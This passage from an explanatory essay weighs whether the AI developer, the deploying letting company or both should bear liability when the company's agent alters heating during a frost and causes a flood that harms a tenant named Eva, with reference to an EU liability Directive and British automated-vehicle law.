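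The main argument for making the developer pay is that only it can retrain the model. The developer also knows far more about the model than any victim does, which is one of the Directive's reasons for easing the burden of proof. It can spread the cost of rare accidents across all its customers, while one serious accident could bankrupt a small letting company. But the developer does not choose what each customer connects to the model. If it had to pay for every accident, it might ban useful but risky applications, or charge careful customers more to cover careless ones.

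The deployer, here the letting company, decides what the agent may do and can stop it. It could have required a person to approve any change to the heating during a frost, and it has less reason to do so if it never has to pay for a flood. But it cannot inspect the model, and may have bought the agent because it lacks the expertise to build one. Britain's law on automated vehicles avoids the question by making one company answerable for how each vehicle drives, but an owner has much less control over how a self-driving car behaves than a business has over its agents.

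Making both companies liable gives each a reason to be careful, and lets the victim claim from one if the other is insolvent. But both then have to insure against the same accident, and they may spend years arguing over their shares of the compensation. A large developer could also use its contracts to pass the cost to smaller customers. The Directive forbids contracts that reduce what a victim can claim, but it does not generally stop companies from dividing the cost among themselves.

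Shared liability seems the fairest arrangement for an outsider like Eva, who had no say in how the companies divided the work. The Directive makes manufacturers share liability, but it doesn't cover a deployer that only wrote the instructions. Eva would have to claim against the letting company under national law, and would probably need to prove that it was careless. The most useful evidence would be a record of who wrote the agent's instructions, who gave it permission to change the heating, and whether anyone had considered what would happen in a frost.
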